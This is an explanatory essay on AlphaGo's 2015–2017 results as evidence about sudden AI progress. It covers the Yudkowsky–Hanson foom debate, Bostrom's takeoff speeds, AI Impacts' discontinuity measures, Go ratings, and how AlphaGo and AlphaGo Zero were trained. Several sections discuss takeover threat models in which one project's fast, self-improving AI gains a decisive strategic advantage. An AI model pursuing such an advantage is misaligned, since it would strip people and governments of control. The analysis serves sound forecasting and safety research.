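# AlphaGo's 2016 victory as evidence about sudden jumps in AI progress

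## The dispute over sudden AI progress and how Go strength is measured

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, built the computer program AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the reigning European champion, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Computers had beaten the best humans at chess in the 1990s, but before AlphaGo no program had won an even game of full-size Go against a professional, and many people thought such a win was still years away.

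AlphaGo's victory interested people who had never played Go because it bore on an older disagreement about how AI will progress. Some writers on AI risk think that the abilities of AI systems may at some point rise very steeply, within months or even days. The leading project might then gain abilities nobody else could match before governments, rivals or safety researchers had time to respond. Others expect AI to advance as most technology does, through many improvements in many places, with the leaders never very far ahead. Direct evidence was scarce in 2016 because the disputed jump had not happened, but AlphaGo looked like a small example of one.

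### Yudkowsky and Hanson in 2008

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued the matter out in a long run of blog posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects them. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which he nicknamed "foom". By fast he meant weeks or hours. At the end of it one AI would be far smarter than anything else around, and could produce in a short time technology that would take humans decades. (He added that the core of his argument did not need such speed, and would survive a takeoff of two years.)

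Yudkowsky's main reason was a feedback loop. An AI that writes a chess program produces only a chess program, but one that finds a better way to store and retrieve memories can, if it relies on the old way itself, put the new one into its own code and work on the next problem with a better mind. Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest gains the same sum every year, so the total return is y = m·t. If the investor reinvests it, the gain is proportional to the total so far, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially. The loop was his reason for not extrapolating past trends, which come from a world without it, though he did not think anyone could predict the future of AI by solving such an equation.

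Yudkowsky also cited evolution as evidence. The human brain is only about three times larger than expected for a primate of our size, yet humans build things far beyond chimpanzees' abilities. He inferred that the search for better minds had met no diminishing returns up to the human level. He also held that intelligence is mostly architecture, which deep insights can improve.

Hanson accepted that growth might speed up enormously, but disputed that the speedup would be "local". He thought historical trends gave reason to watch for a transition to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people make better computer tools, and whose team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in 1968. Hanson knew of no closer example of a small group with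 a head start on self-improving tools. Engelbart's team did not take over anything, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights on top of the few big ones, and that the small ones usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

Hanson restated the disagreement as one about architecture and content. A system's architecture is its most important and least modular features, and its content is its many small, modular ones. If AI systems improve mainly by gaining content, and common standards let developers share it, the whole AI industry may grow very quickly without any single project getting far ahead. If architecture matters most, one team with the right ideas might get far ahead of the rest. Hanson calculated that twenty deep insights, each doubling a system's effectiveness, would together multiply it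 by about a million, which he considered nowhere near enough to take over the world.

Yudkowsky doubted that AI systems would share knowledge. He argued that two AIs of different design that each learn what an apple is will store the idea in forms the other cannot read, and that AI researchers at the time rarely plugged ready-made knowledge into a new program. Hanson answered that almost every technology starts with many incompatible designs and then settles on standards.

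That left a factual question, which Hanson put like this: "What evidence is there for a dense sequence of powerful architectural AI insights?" His own answer changed little. In his later book *The Age of Em*, in a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, he wrote that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly for performance in 60 years of AI research. AlphaGo was an obvious candidate for evidence on the other side, and Yudkowsky used it that way. The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* lists it among his favoured examples of discontinuous progress, along with nuclear weapons and the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who became the leading defender of the gradual view, prefers to point to chess programs, which improved along a fairly smooth curve. (Christiano's gradualism has limits: he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.)

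### Takeoff speed and one project's lead

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom calls it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. In his model, the rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort going into improving it ("optimization power") divided by how hard it is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Past a point he calls crossover, the system itself supplies most of the effort, so the effort rises as the system gets smarter. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, laid out his argument step by step for an online reading group in *Superintelligence 6*, but did not think it held. One objection in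 the discussion beneath her post was that a project would probably have used up the easy gains Bostrom expected around human level, such as buying more hardware or reading the whole internet, before it got there.

Takeoff speed matters because a fast takeoff could give one project what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* quotes his definition of this as a lead in technology and other resources "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". A six-month lead over the next-best project is small in a takeoff that lasts twenty years, and rivals can copy, buy or steal much of what the leader finds, but in a takeoff that lasts one week, the leader would finish before the next project began.

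The lead would have to be enormous, though. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Christiano considered a team with a billion-dollar budget. If its productivity rose 1,000-fold, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and even a 10,000-fold rise would give it only a modest fraction of world output. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without such rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

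How people should prepare also depends on the speed of takeoff. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that in a slow takeoff, researchers can test how systems slightly below human ability behave, and governments have time to get involved. In a fast takeoff, safety measures have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the AI first makes the decisions.

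### Putting a size on a jump

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has tried to make talk of jumps exact. A discontinuity, in AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, is an advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have led one to expect. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) The size comes in years:

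size = (new level − old level) ÷ past progress per year − years elapsed

Suppose the top rating among programs for some game had risen by 50 points a year for a long time, reaching 2,000 in 2010. In 2012, a new program is rated 2,700. The 700-point gain equals 14 years of progress at the old rate but took only 2 years, so the discontinuity is 12 years.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* classes a jump equal to at least ten years of expected progress as substantial, and one of at least a hundred years as large. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly breaks with it. In one series of chess ratings, the group found a jump in 2007 of a little over five years, too small to count as substantial. If a measure stands still for a century and then makes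 all the expected progress at once, the discontinuity is zero because the measure has only returned to its earlier trend.

Every number in that calculation is open to argument, including the past rate. If the last few programs before 2012 had been gaining 100 points a year, someone could fairly call that the current trend, and the 12 years would shrink to 5. AI Impacts leaves the choice of trend to the researcher's judgment. Its rules of thumb treat progress as linear or exponential unless the data very clearly show something else, and require two surprising points in a row to establish a new, faster trend. The choice of curve can affect the result more than anything else. AI Impacts estimates that the steamship *Great Eastern* was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which steepens faster than an exponential.

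The choice of metric matters as much. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but AI Impacts found, on weak evidence, no clear progress in their cost-effectiveness. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces only a minor paper, but the year it goes from 66 to 200 makes society unrecognisable. Someone who later found the right scale would see a steady rate throughout, though people living through it would still have experienced an abrupt change.

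The size of the discontinuity also depends on which inputs are held fixed. Suppose the 2012 program ran on a much bigger computer than its predecessor, and would have rated only 2,300 on the predecessor's machine. Better software then accounts for 300 points, or 6 years of progress at the old rate, and the discontinuity drops to 4 years. But the old rate must also be corrected for hardware. If half of those 50 points a year came from faster computers, software had been adding only 25, so the 300 points represent 12 years of progress and the discontinuity rises back to 10. Correcting the new program's rating but not the trend will therefore understate the jump. Any correction for money, staff or training data should likewise cover both.

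### Jumps, surprises, leads and self-improvement

People debating AlphaGo often conflate four questions that need separate answers: whether performance jumped, whether the result surprised observers, whether one project got far ahead of the others, and whether the system improved itself.

A jump in progress doesn't always surprise people. AI Impacts estimates that the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of trend, but the people who laid it knew it was meant to send messages faster. Observers can also be surprised when there has been no jump, either because they haven't been following the trend or because a company has worked in private for two years and shown only the end product.

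A lead is the gap between the best project and the second best at one moment, while a discontinuity is a jump from the best past systems to the best current one. A jump gives no lasting lead if rivals copy the advance within months. Whether a decisive lead requires a jump is more contested. AI Impacts holds that it arguably requires a large discontinuity. Bostrom, as quoted in a 2020 summary of *Superintelligence*, thought the leading project might gain a decisive lead even if the takeoff was not fast. Kokotajlo (2019) used historical cases to argue for the same possibility in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but a few months later he found an important flaw in one of the key arguments and revised his view.

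*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later look back at the 2008 debate, defines foom as a rapid and localized increase in an AI's intelligence that occurs because the AI recursively improves itself. The term therefore combines claims about speed, one project's lead, and the cause of both. Even a rapid increase need not be discontinuous. AI Impacts notes that each step in a feedback loop is only a little faster than the last, though from the outside the effect could look much like a discontinuity. AlphaGo trained partly on games against itself, but this made it better only at Go, not at designing AI programs, which was done by DeepMind's engineers. AlphaGo is therefore at most indirect evidence about recursive self-improvement.

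### Go, its ranks and the Elo scale

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones don't move once placed, but a player who completely surrounds an enemy group removes it from the board. The aim is to surround more territory than the opponent. Black moves first, and White usually gets a few points in compensation. Go originated in China more than 2,500 years ago, and almost all professionals are from China, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Like chess, Go involves no luck or hidden information, but it is much harder to judge who is winning by counting pieces.

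Go players have traditionally measured strength by handicap. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and the number needed to make the game even measures the gap between the players. Beginners start at around 30 kyu and count down to 1 kyu as they improve, then move to the amateur dan grades, which rise from 1 to about 7. One grade is worth roughly one stone, so a 3 dan gives a 2 kyu four stones. Professionals have a separate dan scale, from 1 to 9, which begins around the top of the amateur one. Its grades are much closer together, perhaps a third of a stone or less. Professionals generally keep their grade for life, so an elderly 9 dan may well lose to a 20-year-old 3 dan. Fan Hui was a professional 2 dan and Lee Sedol a 9 dan, which is good evidence that Lee was stronger but doesn't reliably indicate by how much.

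For that, analysts use Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If one player's rating is d points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a gap of 200 points, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. The expected score is 1/(1 + 0.316), or 0.76, so the stronger player should win about 76 games in 100. A gap of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91, and a gap of 800 gives 0.99.

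The formula predicts results only from the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. Ratings from two separate lists are therefore comparable only if enough games connect the players on them. The formula can also be used to estimate a rating difference from results. A player who wins four games out of five, as AlphaGo did against Lee, has performed about 240 points above the opponent. Five games are weak evidence, however, because a player facing an exact equal will win at least four of five about 19 percent of the time.

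Some authors in this debate convert stones to Elo points at a fixed rate, which is convenient but not quite accurate. A one-stone advantage is worth more Elo points among strong players than among beginners, because strong players make fewer and smaller mistakes, so the advantage decides more of their games. A program that gains one stone a year will therefore appear to accelerate when its progress is measured in Elo.

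## How AlphaGo worked and what it did from 2015 to 2017

AlphaGo combined a search that samples possible continuations with neural networks that predict good moves. Other programmers had already tried both techniques in Go. DeepMind described the first version in the journal *Nature* in January 2016 and a heavily redesigned successor, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017.

### Why exhaustive search fails

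A program could play Go perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game and working backwards from the results. If each position allows b moves and a game lasts d moves, there are about b^d sequences. Julian Schrittwieser, one of AlphaGo's developers, gives typical values in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016), a blog post with the same title as the first *Nature* paper. In Go, b is about 250 and d is about 150, compared with 35 and 80 in chess, so Go has roughly 10^360 sequences and chess has 10^124.

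No computer could search a tree of either size, so size doesn't by itself explain why programs mastered chess first. Chess programs search some moves ahead, then score the position with an evaluation function, a formula that counts the pieces and adjusts for their placement. Nobody had a comparable formula for Go. All stones are worth the same, and whether a group of them is strong or doomed may depend on a fight that ends forty moves later. In 2002 the computer scientist Martin Müller predicted that no simple yet reasonable evaluation function for Go would ever be found. Programs also struggled on a 9-by-9 board, which has far fewer sequences to search. This suggests that evaluation was the bigger obstacle.

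Monte Carlo tree search, which Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006, judges positions without a formula for scoring them. Instead, the program runs rollouts, in which it plays the game out to the end with quick, partly random moves for both sides and records who won. One rollout is very weak evidence, but a position from which White wins 700 rollouts out of 1,000 is probably good for White. The program keeps a tree of the positions it has looked at, with the win rate from each, and uses those rates to choose where to run the next rollout.

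*Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review, calls tree search the first major breakthrough in computer Go and its combination with machine learning the second. Programs had stayed at weak amateur level for decades, but with tree search they became strong amateurs. By 2011 a program called Zen held a 5 dan grade on KGS, an online Go server. Zen in 2012 and another program, Crazy Stone, in 2013 each beat a 9 dan professional with a four-stone head start. According to Schrittwieser, progress then started to level off, and no program had improved on Crazy Stone's result when DeepMind announced AlphaGo.

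### Training the networks

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two kinds of neural network, whose roles Silver and Hassabis (2016) explained in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's public announcement of the program. The policy network proposes likely moves, so the search can ignore most of the 250 possible ones. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search doesn't have to run to the end of the game.

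DeepMind began with the policy network, a convolutional network, which is a type designed for images that detects local patterns across a grid. Its input is 48 numbers for each intersection on the board. Some record whether a black or white stone is there, and others record facts useful to Go players, such as how many enemy stones a move would capture. Its output is a probability for every legal move. DeepMind took about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs on the KGS Go server and adjusted the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make the human's move more probable. After three weeks of training on 50 processors, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57 percent of the time in games not used in training, up from the previous best of 44 percent. This improvement mattered because small gains in prediction brought large gains in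 playing strength.

A network that copies amateurs has no reason to play better than they do, so DeepMind made a second copy and improved it by self-play. The copy played whole games against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. At the end of each game, the program changed the weights according to a simple rule:

change in weights ∝ z × gradient of log p(move | position)

Here z is +1 if the player who made the move won the game and −1 if they lost. The gradient is the direction in which the weights must change to make the move more probable, so the rule makes each of the winner's moves slightly more likely and each of the loser's slightly less. Training on human games follows the same rule with z fixed at +1. The method is crude because a won game may contain terrible moves, but over enough games good moves appear more often on the winning side. DeepMind could run a million games a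 day. The improved network beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. Without any search, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, an open-source program of amateur 2 dan strength that ran 100,000 simulations for each move.

DeepMind trained the value network last. It had the improved policy network play about 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the winner. It used only one position per game because successive positions differ by a single stone and share the same result, so a network trained on all of them can memorise games instead of learning to judge positions. The training took a week on 50 graphics chips (GPUs). The resulting network was roughly what Müller had thought impossible, though it was far from simple, with millions of weights that no person had chosen.

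DeepMind also trained a small, fast policy for rollouts. It matched human moves only 24 percent of the time, but it chose a move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full network.

### How the search chose a move

During a game the weights stayed fixed and the search did the work. For every move a from a position s in its tree, the program stored the policy network's probability P, the number of simulations N that had passed through the move, and their average result Q. Each simulation started from the current position and repeatedly took the move with the highest total of Q and a bonus U. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 *Nature* paper, give the rule for AlphaGo Zero and note that the first AlphaGo used almost the same one:

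choose the move with the largest Q(s,a) + U(s,a)

U(s,a) = c × P(s,a) × √(total simulations from s) ÷ (1 + N(s,a))

The constant c sets how much the program explores. The bonus is large for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as the search visits them more. The search therefore follows the policy network at first and its own results later.

An invented example shows one simulation from start to finish. Results run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, c is 1, and the program has already run 100 simulations from the current position:

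| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 80 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.02 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

Move A has the best average, but the program picks B because it has explored B less. It then applies the same rule to the opponent's replies, with results counted from the opponent's side, and continues down to a position at the edge of the tree. It evaluates that position in two ways. The value network gives +0.30, a modest advantage. A rollout with the fast policy ends in a loss, which counts as −1. AlphaGo weighted the two equally, as *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017) explains, so the position scores 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.35.

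The program passes this score back up the line it followed. Move B now has 20 simulations, and its average falls from 0.05 to (19 × 0.05 − 0.35) ÷ 20 = 0.03. Its total drops to 0.17, still just ahead of A, so the next simulation tries B again. Another result as bad would send the search back to A. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations. This is safer than choosing the move with the highest average, because a move tried only twice may have a high average.

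In DeepMind's experiments, AlphaGo with the value network and no rollouts was stronger than every other Go program and stronger than AlphaGo with rollouts alone, but an equal mixture of the two was best. Less predictably, the search worked better with the policy network that imitated humans than with the one improved by self-play. DeepMind guessed that this was because people play a wider range of moves, which gives the search more to consider. The self-play network worked better for training the value network.

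AlphaGo's search was selective. DeepMind said the program examined 60,000 positions a second, compared with about 200 million for Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997.

### The matches

DeepMind first played AlphaGo against the best existing programs, including Crazy Stone and Zen. On a single machine it won 499 games out of 500, and Silver and Hassabis reported that it beat them even when they started with four free moves. A version that ran on many machines won all 500 of its games and took 77 percent against the single-machine version. (DeepMind also rated the program on various amounts of hardware, and more processors made it stronger.)

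The many-machine version, later known as AlphaGo Fan, played Fan Hui behind closed doors at DeepMind's London office from 5 to 9 October 2015. It won all five formal games, the first by two and a half points and the rest by resignation. Fan won two of the five informal games they also played, which were faster, with no main thinking time and only 30-second periods for each move. The 5–0 score that DeepMind announced in January 2016 covers only the formal games, and AlphaGo's record across all ten was 8–2. Several top professionals who studied the games placed the program near the bottom of the professional ranks, and Lee Sedol thought he could give it a handicap of one or two stones.

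Five months later DeepMind had a stronger version, AlphaGo Lee. According to Silver and colleagues, its design was similar in most respects, with larger networks and longer training. The value network now trained on games played by the full program, including search, instead of games played by the policy network alone. DeepMind repeated this procedure several times, so each stronger program produced better games for training the next. AlphaGo Lee ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designed for neural networks.

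The match took place in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016 for a prize of one million dollars. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three 60-second periods. AlphaGo clinched the match by winning the first three games. Lee won the fourth, and AlphaGo won the fifth. All five games ended in resignation.

The most famous move is the 37th of game 2, when AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally above one of Lee's on the right side of the board, which Go players call a shoulder hit. Michael Redmond, a 9 dan professional who was commentating, called it "creative" and "unique", and most professionals would not have considered it. An Younggil, an 8 dan professional, admired both the move and Lee's answer, and thought the lead changed hands several times before the endgame. His assessment casts doubt on popular accounts that treat the move as the point at which AlphaGo won the game. The move does show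 that search and self-play could take AlphaGo beyond the habits of the amateurs whose games it had copied.

In game 4 AlphaGo was ahead until Lee's 78th move, a wedge in the middle of the board that many professionals called divine. AlphaGo then played poorly and resigned at move 180. Aja Huang, a DeepMind programmer who had placed the stones for AlphaGo during the match, said in June 2016 that its networks had not rated Lee's move as likely. The selection rule helps explain the failure, because a reply with a very small P gets few simulations, and the program may not evaluate it accurately until the opponent has played it. Huang said DeepMind had since corrected the weakness. The loss is also evidence about how much stronger AlphaGo was than the best humans in March 2016.

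Margins of victory are a poor guide to AlphaGo's strength. The program maximised its probability of winning regardless of the margin, so it would choose a move with a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 percent chance of winning by twenty. Commentators several times mistook slack moves for errors when AlphaGo was giving up points it didn't need for the win.

On 29 December 2016 an unknown player called Magister, later Master, began beating professionals on Asian Go servers, playing about ten games a day. By 4 January it had won 60 games and lost none, and DeepMind confirmed that it was a new version of AlphaGo. Its opponents included many of the world's strongest players, and it beat Ke Jie of China, then ranked first, three times. Nearly all the games were fast, with 20 or 30 seconds a move, which probably favoured the computer. A player who wins 95 percent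 of games, which corresponds to a lead of around 500 Elo points, will win 60 in a row only about one time in twenty. The streak is therefore good evidence that Master's lead at that speed was at least that large.

Ke Jie played the same version, AlphaGo Master, at a slower pace in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two. AlphaGo also beat a team of five leading Chinese professionals who could consult each other. DeepMind then retired the program from competition.

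### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, DeepMind published another version, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Instead of the handmade features, it received only the positions of the stones over the last eight turns and whose move it was. It used no rollouts, and a single network that output move probabilities p and a value v replaced the separate policy and value networks.

The larger change was that search became part of the training. In the first AlphaGo, the policy network played its practice games without looking ahead, and the full search came in only when the program played for real. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations, about 0.4 seconds of thought, before every move of every practice game. Each search produced a set of improved move probabilities π, in proportion to how often it had visited each move, and each game produced a winner z. The program then adjusted the network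 to reduce

loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term is small when the network predicts the winner correctly. The second is small when the move probabilities the network gives before any search match those the search produces after 1,600 simulations. Training the network to match the search gives the next search a better starting point, so that search produces better probabilities for the network to learn. After every 1,000 training steps, the program played the new network against the best one so far in 400 games, and adopted the new network if it won more than 55 percent of them.

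DeepMind started the program from random weights, so its first games were nonsense. After three hours it played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. Silver and colleagues report that it overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, although AlphaGo Lee had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it played AlphaGo Lee under the conditions of the Seoul match and won by 100 games to 0, using 4 TPUs to AlphaGo Lee's 48. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11.

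Zero did use some human knowledge. DeepMind built in the rules and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position makes no difference to play. The network design came from image recognition, where researchers had refined it over years, and DeepMind tuned the search settings using networks from preliminary runs. The three days cover only the final training run, not the design work.

To test how much dropping the human games helped, DeepMind trained an identical network on them. It correctly predicted 54 percent of professionals' moves, against 49 percent for Zero, but Zero was beating it within a day. Human data was therefore no advantage after the first hours, and may have been a handicap. A program that started from human games could still become very strong, however. AlphaGo Master did so and kept the handmade features and rollouts, but it used Zero's network design and learning method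 and was already far stronger than AlphaGo Lee.

The network's design made a large difference. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games, pairing the old or new type of layer with separate or combined outputs. The new layers added over 600 Elo points, and the combined outputs added about 600 more. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the program, attributed most of the improvement to the change of algorithm, but the some 1,200 points from network design suggest that both contributed substantially.

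### The published ratings

DeepMind rated the versions against each other in a tournament with five seconds a move. The table gives these ratings, plus one for the three-day AlphaGo Zero and an approximate one for Crazy Stone from a chart in Silver and Hassabis's announcement.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | – | about 1,900 | Beat a 9 dan professional with four stones, 2013 |
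| AlphaGo Fan | 176 GPUs | 3,144 | 5–0 against Fan Hui, October 2015 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs | 3,739 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, March 2016 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4,858 | 60–0 online, January 2017; 3–0 against Ke Jie, May 2017 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4 TPUs | 4,308 | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 4 TPUs | 5,185 | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |

DeepMind also rated the 40-day network without search, having it play the move it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, almost as high as that of the full AlphaGo Fan system. Search added more than 2,000 points. *Multiple Policy Value Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2019) cites this gap as a sign that better training of the network could not easily replace search.

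These Elo ratings are less precise than they look, because most of them rest on games between programs from one family, which can exaggerate differences. Suppose a new version learns to steer every game into a kind of fight that its predecessor misjudges. It might win 95 percent of the time, which the Elo formula turns into a gap of about 510 points. Against a human who doesn't share the weakness, the improvement would be much smaller. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this "self-play bias". They added the results of the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches to the calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been "unrealistically high".

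That correction helps most with the two versions that played those matches. The calculation included no human games for Master or Zero, so the 1,119-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and Master depends on how the programs did against each other. Master's 60 online wins are consistent with a gap of that size, but also with a much smaller one.

DeepMind's measurements in handicap stones give a rough check on the Elo ratings. In May 2017 it said that AlphaGo Lee could give AlphaGo Fan three stones, and that Master was three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee. The first three stones correspond to 595 Elo points and the next three to 1,119, so the value of a stone rises from about 200 points to about 370. Some increase is normal at higher levels of play. Self-play bias may also account for some of it, but the published figures aren't enough to separate the two effects.

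## The case that AlphaGo showed capability can jump

Yudkowsky made this case in three short pieces: a Facebook post of 27 January 2016 about the win over Fan Hui, an essay written during the Lee Sedol match that March, and a post of October 2017 about AlphaGo Zero. They contain five arguments for different conclusions. Some are about jumps in performance, others are about how far one project can pull ahead, and one is mostly about how soon general AI might arrive. A reader can accept one and reject the rest.

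### The January 2016 warning

People sometimes asked Yudkowsky what would show that little time remained before general AI. In the January post, he wrote that AlphaGo was such a sign, while Deep Blue's win over Kasparov and self-driving cars were not. He added that he had already told people privately to watch for a neural program performing far above the trend in Go.

Chess-style search works badly in Go, and human masters rely on intuitions they develop through practice. Yudkowsky thought they could do this because the cortex's way of learning generalises well, even to a game that evolution never prepared it for. If an artificial network could learn something similar, he reasoned, then perhaps human intelligence is not that complicated and current algorithms already include some of its foundations. He had seen a sign of the same thing in DeepMind's earlier Atari system, in which one network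 design learned many old video games. He was alarmed by what the result implied about the difficulty of building general AI, though he did not conclude that deep learning itself would lead to it.

This argument about timelines would work just as well if Go programs had been improving steadily for years and a neural network had been the next step. DeepMind's results support it in part. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, the *Nature* paper, reports that the networks played about as well without search as the best earlier programs did with thousands of simulated games. Choosing moves without search looks something like intuition, but the networks alone played at amateur strength, and AlphaGo needed search as well to beat Fan Hui. It also needed far more practice than a person does. Someone playing ten games a day would take about 44 years to play the 160,000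 human games it started from.

The post also made a point about discontinuity. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo counted against the belief that progress always stays on a smooth exponential, with no sudden boosts from new algorithms. The belief had failed, he wrote, even in a case where no AI was improving itself. He considered this obvious already, but thought AlphaGo would make it easier for other people to see. (He suggested that the next sign might be a similar jump in programming ability.)

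To show that AlphaGo was above trend, Yudkowsky said DeepMind had observed "a break of at least one decade faster than trend in computer Go". DeepMind's paper, "Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search", reports no such break. It calls the win "a feat previously thought to be at least a decade away", which describes what people expected. Its main text doesn't plot Go strength against time, and its chart of playing strength compares programs from a single tournament, without dates.

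The paper cites three sources for the expectation that the win was at least ten years off: a survey of game-playing programs from 2000, Müller's review of computer Go from 2002, and a 2014 article in the magazine *Wired*. That forecast would have been correct in 2000 or 2002, so only the *Wired* article could show that anyone was badly wrong in 2015. Yudkowsky therefore treated evidence of surprise as evidence of a discontinuity. AlphaGo may still have been well above trend, but showing that requires dated ratings of earlier programs, which the paper's remark can't replace. The mistake weakens the timelines argument less, because that argument depends more on what kind of program won than on when it won.

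### DeepMind's lead over other Go programmers

By March the question had shifted from how well AI could play Go to who had the strongest program. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, argued that everything about AlphaGo fitted the "local" side of his 2008 debate with Hanson. In his account, one company had a big insight, jumped far ahead of everyone else, and stayed ahead even though it had published how the October version worked.

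Hanson had expected AI projects to depend on a large economy of developers who trade components and accumulated know-how. As far as Yudkowsky knew, DeepMind had not worked with any of the companies that sold Go programs, and its design used very little of the fine-tuning that had made the best open-source programs strong. DeepMind kept the widely known idea of Monte Carlo tree search but worked out most of the details from scratch. Similarly, for its Atari system, DeepMind had used one general learning program to recreate the expertise for each game, because this was easier than hiring experts or buying players from specialist firms.

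Yudkowsky also returned to a 2008 exchange with Hanson, in which he had pointed out that AI companies did not trade modules. As he remembered it, Hanson answered that this was because AI was still terrible, and that trade would come as it improved. By 2016 AI had improved, but Yudkowsky saw no more trade than before.

This argument is about one project's lead, so it would apply even if Go strength had risen smoothly, provided that DeepMind was alone at the front. The description of DeepMind's independence is broadly right, but it omits how much public research went into the program. DeepMind modelled its fast rollout policy on earlier published work, including work on the open-source program Fuego, and followed a decade of research on predicting expert moves. Hanson could fairly call that a community sharing its results, even if its members didn't sell each other modules.

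Rivals' failure to catch up before the Seoul match is also weak evidence about how long a lead would last. DeepMind published its method in late January and the match began on 9 March, so rivals had about six weeks to copy it.

In 2017 Yudkowsky explained the lead differently. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, he gave two possible reasons why nobody else could immediately build AlphaGo Zero. Google had TPUs, chips that were not generally available, and DeepMind was unusually skilled at using existing ideas, such as residual networks, a network design from image recognition. These advantages could keep one laboratory ahead, but such a lead is easier to erode than one based on an idea nobody else has had, because competitors can buy chips and hire skilled people.

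### Crossing the human range

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, had compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After AlphaGo's 2016 victory, Yudkowsky joked on Twitter that Mars had gone from its first human landing to overpopulation in only five months, the time between AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol.

In the March essay he turned the joke into a forecast that someone would get an exciting result with a more general algorithm than AlphaGo's, the company would put a great deal of research effort and computing power into it, and something much more significant would happen five months later. On this view, the jumps should grow as hardware improves, because each new insight can immediately be applied on all existing computers. AI researchers call such unused computing power a hardware overhang.

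A further premise is that human ability occupies a very small part of the range of possible ability. A program that is improving quickly would then spend little time near the human level, and at a randomly chosen moment it would almost certainly be much worse or much better than people. DeepMind had fixed the date of the Seoul match in advance instead of waiting until AlphaGo was just good enough, so a close match would have been a coincidence. While the first game was still in doubt, Yudkowsky tweeted that he would be most surprised if either player won three games instead of four or five. The essay describes the whole period in which programs and top professionals were evenly matched as "a week in late January".

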